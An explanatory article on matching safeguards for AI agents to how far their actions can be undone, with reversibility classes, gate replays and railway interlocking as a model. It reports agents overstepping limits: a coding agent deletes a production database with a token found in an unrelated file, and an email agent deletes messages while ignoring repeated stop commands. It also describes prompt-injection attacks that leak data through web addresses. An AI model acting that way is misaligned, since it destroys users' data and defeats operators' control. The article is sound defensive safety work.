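# Graduated Interlocks for AI Agents: Matching Safeguards to How Far an Action Can Be Undone

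## What it means to put an agent's actions in stages

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools to run code, change files, query databases or send messages. Many of these actions change nothing, others are easy to undo, and a few are permanent. Graduated interlocks are safeguards matched to these differences. The people who deploy an agent sort its actions into stages by how hard they are to undo and give each stage its own check, light where a mistake would do little harm and strict where nobody could repair it. The word "interlock" comes from older engineering, such as railways, where interlocking stops a signaller from setting routes that would bring two trains into conflict. Software agents with access to live systems raise a similar problem, as a small company found out in April 2026.

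### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent for a routine task. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the system separate from "production", the version customers use. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post Crane wrote the following day, is the fullest account of what happened next.

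The agent ran into a credential mismatch (roughly, its login details were not the ones the system expected). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also gave control over everything else in the account. The agent sent a single request, Railway's servers carried it out without asking for confirmation, and within nine seconds the production database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so those were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

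On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data. In the company's public statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site and that the deletion had only made the backups "look unavailable". Crane confirmed the recovery on Sunday and said that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds,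 limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the broadest kind had been the easiest to create.

According to Railway's statement, a person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that deleted one through the API had no such period. The same deletion could therefore be easy or very hard to undo, depending on how it was made. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both routes.

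The rescue also depended on how the data was deleted. A few weeks later another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a database command had wiped a live business's records. The reply on the support forum was that Railway's snapshots covered the deletion of a volume, which happens in Railway's own infrastructure, but not a command run inside a database that was otherwise working normally.

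### Gates and interlocks

Each action an agent requests is a tool call. At PocketOS, reading the file with the token was one tool call and sending the deletion request was another. The harness is the software around the model that carries out these calls. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the software that provides the control loop, tool execution and turn management. Because the calls pass through the harness, it can also block them.

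Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines the harness more widely, counting the model's instructions as part of it along with the guardrails. For safety, it is better to separate instructions from guardrails, because the instructions failed at PocketOS. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them. (Git is a system for tracking versions of code.) It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own past action is weak evidence of the cause, but this one fits a detail in Aquino (2026), *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, which reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in production. Read literally, the rule does not cover this case, since deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane concluded, "System prompts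 are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before its task.

A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. The person or model that decides at the gate is the reviewer, although many gates need no reviewer and only test a condition. At PocketOS, Cursor's harness could have held back the command, Railway's API could have asked for confirmation, and a narrower token would have made the request fail. Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer as it happened, but his presence was not a gate because the command could run without his approval.

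An interlock is a stricter kind of gate. It sits outside the agent, permits an action only while stated conditions hold, and keeps those conditions from changing until the action is over. Suppose a gate lets an agent delete a table only if a backup exists. If a cleanup job removes the backup after the gate has checked for it but before the deletion runs, the data is lost. An interlock would also keep the cleanup job from removing the backup until the deletion had finished.

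Every action that can do lasting damage has a commit point, the moment after which nobody can withdraw it. A deletion through Railway's old API reached that point as soon as the request arrived. Abdelwahab says the company aims to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible".

### A ladder of five stages

A stage is a group of actions that are about equally hard to undo and share one safeguard. Five stages are enough for most purposes: observing, drafting or simulating, making changes that are easy to undo, making changes that are hard to undo, and taking actions that can't be undone.

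In a constructed example, a company keeps the records of its 40,000 customers in one database table. It asks an agent to replace that table with a better-designed one and then let the customers know. The agent first reads the schema, which describes the table's columns and what each may contain. It writes a script for the change and tests it on a copy of the database. Then it builds the new table in production, copies the rows across and points the company's application at the new table, leaving the old one in place. When everything seems to work, it deletes the old table. Finally, it emails all 40,000 customers and asks them to check their details.

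| Stage | Step in the example | What undoing it takes | A safeguard that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the schema | Nothing | Read-only access, limited to what the task needs |
| Draft or simulate | Rehearse on a copy | Throw the copy away | A separate environment with no production passwords |
| Change reversibly | Build the new table and switch to it | Switch back to the old table | Automatic checks, and a notice to the operator |
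| Change at a cost | Drop the old table | Restore a backup and re-enter what it lacks | Approval, plus an interlock on a tested backup |
| Act irreversibly | Email the customers | Not possible | A person's approval of the exact text and recipients |

The switch to the new table is reversible because the company can restore the earlier state exactly. Dropping the old table is compensable because the company can reach an equivalent state that it accepts, at a cost with a known limit. Sending the email is irreversible. The company can send a correction, but people will have already read the first message. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) note in *Can You Undo It?* that a backup cannot undo a disclosure.

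These placements depend on circumstances. Without a backup, dropping the table belongs in the last stage. The switch in production can also move to a later stage without anyone noticing. If 50 new customers sign up after the switch, going back to the old table loses their records unless someone copies them over first. Waghmare and Sufi, whose own scheme sorts actions into five reversibility classes, reproduced this problem on a small scale. They created a table, later added a row to it, and then undid the creation by dropping the table. This returned the database to its original state but also deleted the added row.

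Actions in the lowest stage can also be dangerous. When the agent at PocketOS opened the file with the token, it changed nothing, so the action counts as observing. But the token gave the agent the means to delete everything, so the safeguard in the first row limits what the agent can read as well as what it can write.

Ordering the stages also lets each one supply evidence for the next gate. The rehearsal produces a row count and a list of errors. The gate before production can be set to open only if the count matches the original and the list is empty, which an agent that skipped the rehearsal could not show.

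The number of stages is a choice, and some schemes use more than five. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose twelve classes of action for agents in banks, starting with reading, analysing and drafting. Moving funds and filing reports with a regulator come near the top, and the last class is creating further agents or giving them credentials. They rank these classes separately from the agent's autonomy. Based on the action alone, they rate a fully autonomous read-only agent as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, though sensitive data can make reading riskier.

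*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction: whether a human must approve an action is a workflow decision, while whether anyone can undo it depends on how the tool works and how practical a rollback would be. A manager's approval, for example, does not make an email easier to recall. But how practical a rollback is also depends on the agent's surroundings. The taxonomy in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which draws on 695 documented incidents, attributes what users can see, stop and undo to how an agent is deployed, not just to the model. Railway's two routes to the same deletion are consistent with that finding.

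### Why one safeguard cannot serve every stage

No single rule works well for every action, as the database example shows. Say the job takes 200 tool calls, nearly all of them reads and test runs. If a person must approve each call, they have probably stopped reading the requests by the time the perhaps three that matter arrive. (Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).) A ban on all changes to production would be safe, but the company would never get its new table. Letting everything run and keeping a good log works for the first three stages but fails at the email, because a log can't undo a sent message. A delay would have spared PocketOS its weekend of trouble, but delaying every action would make an agent useless, since it would have to wait 48 hours even to read a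 schema.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, treats uniform oversight as a design mistake because it either greatly slows routine work or lets a high-consequence decision through. The guidance recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers before anything executes. Consumer products have a simpler version. Anthropic explains that a user of Claude's apps can always allow the agent to read a calendar but still require approval before it sends an invitation.

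An advantage of a uniform rule is that nobody can put an action in the wrong stage. A graduated scheme depends on sorting actions correctly, and if the agent's explanation is accurate, the PocketOS deletion was a sorting error, because the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one. The uniform rule that would have caught this error is the strictest one, which requires approval for every call, but people are also quickest to stop applying that rule carefully.

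### How often agents act irreversibly

The rarer top-stage actions are, the more a graduated scheme saves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other businesses run their own agents on Claude, and had Claude classify each call from its context. 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer.

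If those figures are about right, requiring approval for every action would send reviewers about 125 requests for each irreversible action. With no approval requirement, about 8,000 irreversible actions would have gone through without review in this sample alone.

The figures are rough, though, and have known biases. They cover only one provider. Software engineering makes up nearly half the calls, partly because coding agents make many small edits in a row and the sample counts individual calls rather than whole jobs. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably security tests. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and where they could check Claude's labels, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, some customers may review an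 agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. The study predates August 2026, when Anthropic began to make an automated check the default in Claude Code, in place of a person's approval of each action.

The most important limitation for a scheme of stages is that Claude judged each call separately. Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so the study cannot show how harmless steps add up to a harmful one. Claude also could not see the systems behind a customer's tools. A careful classifier that saw only the PocketOS deletion request would probably have marked it irreversible, which would have been wrong because Railway had backups at another site. The call that opened the token file, judged alone, would have looked like an agent reading some text.

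## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

To classify the PocketOS deletion correctly, a reviewer would have needed facts missing from the request, such as which copies of the data existed and who could restore them. Waghmare and Sufi have people record such facts for each tool in advance. Their scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five classes, a registry that assigns one to each of 536 tools, and a program that looks up every proposed call and decides whether to hold it for approval. AI helped draft the registry, but the lookup does not use a model.

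### Five classes

| Class | Name | What undoing takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step that reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
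| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R0 covers observing and most drafting. R2 and R3 split the stage of hard-to-undo changes by whether the agent could make the repair itself.

An action's class describes what happens if the call works as requested, so it doesn't cover tool malfunctions. The class also depends on who is acting. This matters most for R1, which lets an agent act first and tell people afterwards. R1 has three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. The actor must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

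Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An audit log may contain a record of exactly what a document used to say, but an agent without permission to edit the document can't restore it. An agent can correct a wrong price in an online shop within a minute, but a customer may already have ordered at the wrong price.

The PocketOS deletion did not meet the second requirement. Railway still had a copy of the data, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore it, so in hindsight the deletion belongs in R3. Given what PocketOS knew that Friday, R4 would have been the reasonable label.

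The difference between R1 and R2 can be small. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a small database system, and then dropped it. When the table used automatic row numbering, SQLite left behind an empty internal table. This leftover is harmless, but the database is not in its original state, so the undo counts as compensation.

Deliberately sending something to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. Incidental notifications don't affect an action's class, so editing a shared document is classed by the edit alone, even if it also emails the document's followers. This exception keeps much ordinary office work out of R4, but the recipients have still learned something, and Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

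### From a tool call to a class

You often can't tell from a tool's name what a call will do. An agent with a tool that sends requests to Railway's API would use the same tool to add a domain or delete a volume.

The registry gives each tool a base class that reflects the broadest effect it can have, and adds rules that lower the class for particular arguments. For example, a file editor's preview option can lower a call to R0 because a preview doesn't change the file. The program tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or fits no rule, the base class applies. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class.

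A rule that lowers an action's class should match only a narrow form known to be safe. Checking that the action contains no dangerous words is not enough. Most database queries that begin with SELECT only read data, but some call a stored function that deletes old customer records. A rule that checked only the first word would wrongly lower the class of such a query.

Tools missing from the registry get R4 unless they come with a description from a trusted source. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to AI models. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a server can attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. The defaults are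 cautious, so a tool with no hints is treated as one that may make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with the outside world.

A malicious server can annotate a file-deleting tool as read-only. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires software that receives annotations to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

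Waghmare and Sufi use trusted hints to assign tools to classes. Read-only tools become R0, and any other tools that reach the outside world become R4. Destructive tools that stay inside a closed system become R3, and the remaining closed-system tools become R1. No tools become R2, because the hints don't cover whether compensation exists. The destructive hint distinguishes overwriting and deleting from adding, but it doesn't show whether a change can be undone. Sending an email destroys nothing but may be impossible to undo, while a deleted file may be recoverable from a saved copy.

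The hints also belong to the tool and stay the same for every call, so a tool that can run any database command currently has one set of hints for every command. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, an MCP working group has taken up the question of whether software should evaluate some hints at the time of the call.

An operator can override an action's class and record the reason, but cannot lower the class of a disclosure. For example, saving a copy of a private file before each edit can justify R1, provided the program has confirmation that the copy was saved before it runs the edit.

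### How far to trust the labels

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of these, 333 are in R0, 115 are in R4, and the other 88 are in the three classes in between. All the labels are still drafts.

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including every R1 and R2 entry, and declined to rate two of the 150 for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but only 17 of the 80 in the middle classes. Sufi confirmed the label for one of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry.

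That is a poor result for the class in which an agent may change things without asking. The check was not independent, though, because Sufi is one of the scheme's two designers, and for 139 of the ratings Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. It put a browser's search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option to write the results to a file. Neither set of labels can be treated as correct, but the mismatch is a good reason to test an undo before relying on an R1 label.

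Waghmare and Sufi also compared the registry with the tools' own annotations. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 had a different class in the registry from the one derived from their hints. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether a call needs approval. Using the hints instead of the registry would add an approval requirement for 41 tools and remove one for 20. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint but are rated irreversible in the registry. Because the registry is itself a draft, the comparison cannot show which classification is wrong.

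### When an undo destroys later work

Testing an undo requires running it, as Waghmare and Sufi did with files, Git, SQLite and web browsers. In their SQLite case, dropping a table also deleted a newer row, and this kind of result turned out to be typical.

The file tests compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had also edited it. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original exactly but erased the other editor's work every time. A more careful method first checked whether the file had changed since the agent's edit, and left it alone if it had. The third method, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other one if the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the decision to a person if they were on the same line.

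The registry puts making a Git commit, a saved step in a project's history, in R1 because a command called a soft reset can undo the latest commit. This worked in ordinary cases. But when a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way. The R1 label is therefore correct only under conditions missing from the registry entry.

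A label can also be too strict. The registry rates SQLite's general write command R4 because each change is committed before the agent gets its reply, so a later rollback has no effect. But when the researchers had saved the old values first, they could safely reverse an update. The reversal applied only if the row still held what the agent had written, so it did not overwrite later changes.

Closing a browser tab shows how much one tool name can hide. The researchers typed text into test pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back:

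| Where the text was | Reopening the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopening it in Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Recovered | Lost |
| Text box that saves every keystroke in the browser | Recovered | Recovered |
| Rich-text editor, unsaved | Lost | Lost |

In the registry, closing a tab is R3, and Sufi rated closing the browser R4. Either rating could be too high, depending on the page and the browser. The researchers tested two short drafts per case and operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the results are weak evidence of how often people lose text. They do show that anyone who classifies "close tab" without knowing what is in the tab is guessing.

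### What the gate would have caught

To test the scheme as a gate, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the calls the gate would have paused for approval. The runs came from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the data they read, and τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

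The attackers' instructions were present in 949 runs, and the attack succeeded in 47. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47. A simple rule that pauses at every write would have stopped 18 of the 29, and the full gate would have stopped all of them. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the full gate would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

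The difference comes from the session guard, a part of the program that tracks whether an agent has read any data. Once it has, the guard raises to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. No destination had approval in the replay. All 11 extra catches depend on applying this rule to web page fetches. To fetch a page, the agent sends the page's address to a server, and an attacker can get the agent to put private data into that address. When web visits were counted as ordinary reading, the gate's score fell back to 18 of 29.

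Treating web visits as a possible leak is reasonable, because data can get out that way. But the guard contributed only a little to the result. An earlier version of the scheme put every web visit in R4 and also caught all 29, with 1,911 pauses in the runs without an attack. Tracking what the agent had read avoided seven of those pauses.

The replay is less encouraging about whether a graduated scheme interrupts people less. In the customer-service runs, the five classes and the simple write rule each caused 1,819 pauses. Of the 770 attack-free runs that originally succeeded across both benchmarks, only 119 would have finished without a pause. This is probably because few of the changes in these tasks, such as altering bookings and orders, fall into R1, the only class of change allowed without approval. Sorting reduces interruptions most where agents mainly read or edit private files. No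 person answered the approval requests, so the replay also cannot show whether reviewers would have refused the 29 harmful actions.

### Searching for a way back

A registry stores judgements made earlier. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a program that searches for a way to undo a change each time an agent proposes one. For each tool, people must still record in advance whether another tool reverses its effect exactly, whether it can reverse its own effect under some condition, or whether another tool compensates for it at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. They also record whether the tool uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside the system.

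From these descriptions and the current state of the database, the program tries to build a sequence of recovery steps. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal gets a weight *w*, which expresses how confident the person who described the tool was. A compensating step gets *w* × (1 − loss). Anything irreplaceable or external gets zero. The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step *u*:

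φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

The agent may go ahead only if the score is at least 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, a compensating step scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.30, it scores 0.665, and the program blocks the call no matter how good the other steps are. The score is a prediction, since the program never runs the recovery sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, scoring how well the agents completed their tasks. In the airline domain, four of the six models improved, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain improved, and some got much worse. In the retail domain, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, the program most often blocked the tool that processes returns of delivered goods,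 a legitimate customer request.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues let the program accept only exact reversals. No airline tool has one, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search.

POLAR has trouble in the shop because it blocks any call with a low score. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would send the call to a person, who could see that the customer wanted the return. Kang and colleagues built a version that requires confirmation, but their surviving records were too incomplete to tell how well it worked.

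### Measuring a whole set of tools

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent (by which they mean actions that change nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. If a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent only has to undo it. If it conflicts with a compensable one, somebody has to accept a loss, and if it conflicts with an irreversible one, nobody can fully satisfy the new instruction, even with a better planner. This follows directly from the definitions, as they note in their proof, but it implies that the way to make an agent more flexible is to change its tools.

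They summarise the tools available for a task *T* in a reversibility ratio:

ρ(*T*) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

If six of an agent's eight tools only read or make exactly reversible changes, its ratio is 0.75. In tests with simulated tools for tasks such as booking a venue or sending a proposal, the agent received a new instruction partway through. With the undo method that Zhai and colleagues propose, results averaged 3.70 out of 5 for quality at a ratio of 1, and 2.92 at 0.25. Having to undo things explains only part of that drop, because scores also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for agents that knew the final instructions from the start.

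The ratio counts tools, however, and agents don't use their tools equally often. About one in five tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry is irreversible, compared with 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The two figures cover different tools and come from different raters, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that agents have many irreversible tools that they seldom use. Zhai and colleagues use the ratio to derive a minimum number of hard-to-undo actions in a run, but that minimum would hold only if the agent used every tool about equally often. The ratio is more useful for deciding which tools to give an agent than for predicting how many approvals its work will need.

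The schemes also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, and POLAR gives it a score of zero. The right classification depends on the message, since a correction fully fixes a wrong meeting time but does nothing about a leaked medical record. A gate that cannot distinguish between such messages has to treat every email as irreversible.

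### Reversibility and severity

Reversibility is how much of the earlier state somebody can get back, and severity is how much harm an action does. Waghmare and Sufi deliberately separate the two. A leaked customer list and a thank-you note sent to a supplier are both R4 because nobody can recall either one, but only the leak does any harm.

An action can also do harm even when it is easy to repair. Suppose an agent charges a customer €2,000 twice. The company can refund the second charge, so the action is R2, but the refund takes several days and the customer's rent payment fails in the meantime. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

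A gate based only on reversibility would hold up the thank-you note, and it might let the double charge through if the operator had approved a budget for R2 actions. In the replay, a rule that paused only at high-severity actions interrupted attack-free runs 1,087 times, 43% less than the full gate, but it would have stopped only nine of the 29 harmful actions. An operator can require approval when an action is either severe or hard to undo, and can cap an agent's spending even on payments the company could refund.

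### The database example, step by step

The agent that replaces a company's customer table and emails 40,000 people takes actions in four of the five classes. If it cannot restore the backup itself, it also takes an action in the fifth, R3.

| Step | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the schema | R0 | Sending the schema to an outside service makes it R4 |
| Write the script and rehearse on a copy | R0 | If the copy can still send real emails, R4 |
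| Build the new table and copy the rows | R1 | If dropping the new table would leave something behind, R2 |
| Point the application at the new table | R1 | Once customers add or change records, R2 |
| Drop the old table | R2 | R3 if only an administrator can restore the backup, R4 if there is no backup |
| Email the customers | R4 | Nothing |

The switch to the new table is harder to classify because it stops meeting the requirements for R1 when the first new customer signs up. At that point an outsider has acted on the changed state, but the agent has made no further call, so nothing has triggered a gate to check the switch again. Reversing the switch is also a tool call and needs its own class, based on what the tables contain at the time of the reversal.

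## How railway interlocking works, and what the same logic looks like for an agent

A condition can hold when somebody checks it and fail soon afterwards, as with the switch to the new table. At a railway junction, the points must stay in the right position from the time the signaller checks them until the train has passed. Interlocking ensures this by checking a set of conditions and then keeping them fixed until the train is through.

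### Setting one route

Suppose a train is waiting outside a station and the signaller wants to bring it into platform 3. On the way it must cross the track that trains use to leave platform 2. The signaller requests the route on a panel or screen, often by selecting its start and end.

The interlocking compares the request with a table that engineers drew up for this layout. For each route, the table lists the routes that conflict with it, the required position of each set of points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another), and the sections of track that must be empty. If the signaller has already set a route out of platform 2, the request for platform 3 has no effect.

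If nothing conflicts, the interlocking moves the points and locks them. A stone can jam points halfway, so detectors must confirm that the rails have moved all the way across. The track ahead must also be empty. The signal changes from red to a proceed light only when all these conditions are met.

From that moment nobody can move the points, not even the signaller. The signaller can still cancel the route, which turns the signal red at once. But a driver who is already close may have seen the proceed light and be unable to stop in time. The points therefore stay locked until the train has gone through, or until enough time has passed for it to have stopped. Engineers call this "approach locking". If the train does go through, the signaller can use each section's points for another train once the last carriage has left that section.

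### Why a broken wire shows red

Many railways detect trains with a track circuit. A power supply sends a weak current along one rail of a section, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) and back along the other rail. While the current flows, it holds the relay up, and the interlocking treats the section as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current takes that shorter path, and the relay drops. A broken wire or a dead battery also makes the relay drop, so the signal turns red even if no train is there.

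A proceed light therefore depends on continuous evidence that the track is empty, and losing that evidence causes a delay instead of a collision. But rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels and hide a train.

Engineers also keep the interlocking separate from the signaller's controls. The panel can crash or send any request in any order, but it cannot clear a signal by itself. A railway can therefore replace the panel with a computer that requests routes automatically, and the interlocking will still reject conflicting routes. Modern interlockings run on special-purpose hardware, and many keep their logic in memory that is hard to alter.

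### From lever frames to Clapham Junction

The earliest interlockings were mechanical. Each signal and each set of points had its own lever, and steel bars between the levers blocked any movement that would create a conflict. Bricklayers Arms Junction in London had an interlocking in 1843, and John Saxby patented a design in 1856. By 1873, the London and North Western Railway alone had 13,000 interlocked levers.

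Interlocking became a legal requirement on British passenger lines after an accident near Armagh, in Ireland, in June 1889. A crowded excursion train stalled on a hill, the crew uncoupled the rear carriages, and the carriages rolled back into the next train. About 80 people died. The Regulation of Railways Act, passed that year, let the government order companies to interlock their points and signals. It also covered automatic brakes, which come on when a train divides, and the block system, which allows only one train at a time into each section of line. Better brakes or a block system could have prevented the collision, but interlocking alone would not have.

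Faulty work on the equipment can make an interlocking fail even when its logic is correct. In November 1988 a technician rewiring a signal near Clapham Junction in south London fitted a new wire but left the old one in place, still live at one end and loose at the other. Two weeks later, further work in the same room disturbed the loose end, and it touched its old terminal. The wire then fed current to a relay that should have lost power whenever a train stood beyond the signal. On the morning of 12 December the signal showed proceed while a train was stopped ahead, and a packed commuter train ran into the back of it. Thirty-five people died. Nobody had done an independent wire count, which would have revealed the extra wire.

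### The same steps for an agent

An agent is in the signaller's position. It can request anything, and separate software, the gate, decides whether the request takes effect. Nobody has to prove that the agent will always make the right request, provided the gate is sound and the agent cannot edit it or any file that holds its settings.

Preconditions correspond to the positions of the points. Like the interlocking, the gate should check the result of a command, not whether the command was given. For a backup, it should require a successful test restore, because a message that the job has finished shows only that somebody ran it.

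Conflicts also arise when several agents use the same system. The cleanup job that removes a backup too early could be a second agent, and if the two agents run in separate harnesses, neither harness can detect the conflict. Railways have the same problem on the line between neighbouring signal boxes, and they solve it with a shared lock that prevents both boxes from sending trains towards each other. For two agents, the natural place for a shared lock is the database or storage service they both use.

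In software, it is hard to keep a condition true from the check to the end of the action. A program can lock a table or a backup, but if the program crashes, the lock may stay in place for good. Programmers often solve this with a lock that expires after, say, ten minutes, but a slow deletion may still be running when the lock on its backup expires. Approach locking suggests a safer order, in which the gate withdraws the agent's permission, waits until any request already on its way must have finished or failed, and then releases the backup.

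The gate should block an action when a check returns no result. If a rule blocks a deletion only when the backup check reports a failure, the deletion will go through when the check crashes and reports nothing. The rule should permit the deletion only when the check reports success for the specific table and backup involved.

Refusing can also be risky. A train at a red light is usually fairly safe, but an agent that stops halfway through copying a table may leave the company with two incomplete ones. Database transactions help by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

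Old credentials and forgotten bypasses are the software equivalent of the loose wire at Clapham Junction. Anything that found the token at PocketOS could use it to run the deletion command directly, regardless of any checks elsewhere. Operators can look for ways around a gate by attempting a forbidden action on a test system whenever the gate changes.

### A locking table for the database example

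The table below applies these ideas to the last two steps of the customer-table job. The periods are examples, and a company would choose its own.

| | Drop the old table | Start the email batch |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true first | A test restore has reproduced all 40,000 rows, and the application has not used the old table for a week | A person has approved this exact text and list of recipients, and the new table is in use |
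| How the gate finds out | It runs the restore itself and reads the database's access log | It compares the text and the list with the approved copies |
| What nobody may do meanwhile | Delete the backup, switch the application back, or alter either table's structure | Edit the text or the list, or start a second batch |
| If a check gives no answer | Refuse | Refuse, and if contact fails midway, send nothing more until the mail service's log shows who has the message |
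| What ends the hold | The database confirms the drop, but the backup stays locked for another 30 days | The mail service reports every message as sent or cancelled |

The backup stays locked after the drop because the drop is compensable only while the backup exists. The email batch needs something like approach locking. If the operator cancels it after 15,000 messages, the gate immediately stops passing messages to the mail service. But some messages are still in the service's queue, so the text and the list stay locked until the queue is empty. Otherwise a corrected batch could start before then, and some customers would get both versions.

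Writing out the conditions also reveals a weakness in the original plan, which drops the old table before emailing the customers. The email asks customers to check their details, and any errors they report will be easiest to trace while the old table still exists. A better locking table would forbid dropping the old table until some time after the email is sent.

### Red signals and locked points

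Railways use both instructions and locks. Locked points cannot move, but a red signal is an instruction, and a driver who misses it can go past. Many railways have therefore added equipment that applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal. A rule in an agent's prompt is like a red signal without that equipment, because the rule can't stop an agent that fails to follow it.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, found this out in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent she was running on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation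 to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost.

The agent began clearing out old messages. Over three minutes Yue asked it what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

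According to VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass*, a guide to the agent's memory, Yue's instruction existed only in the conversation. Saving it to a file would have protected it from compaction, but the agent could still have disobeyed it. An inbox login that allowed reading but not deleting would have prevented deletions regardless of what the agent remembered. Yue's stop commands were also messages for the model to interpret, so the agent could disobey them too. Revoking the login would have stopped the deletions without the model's cooperation.

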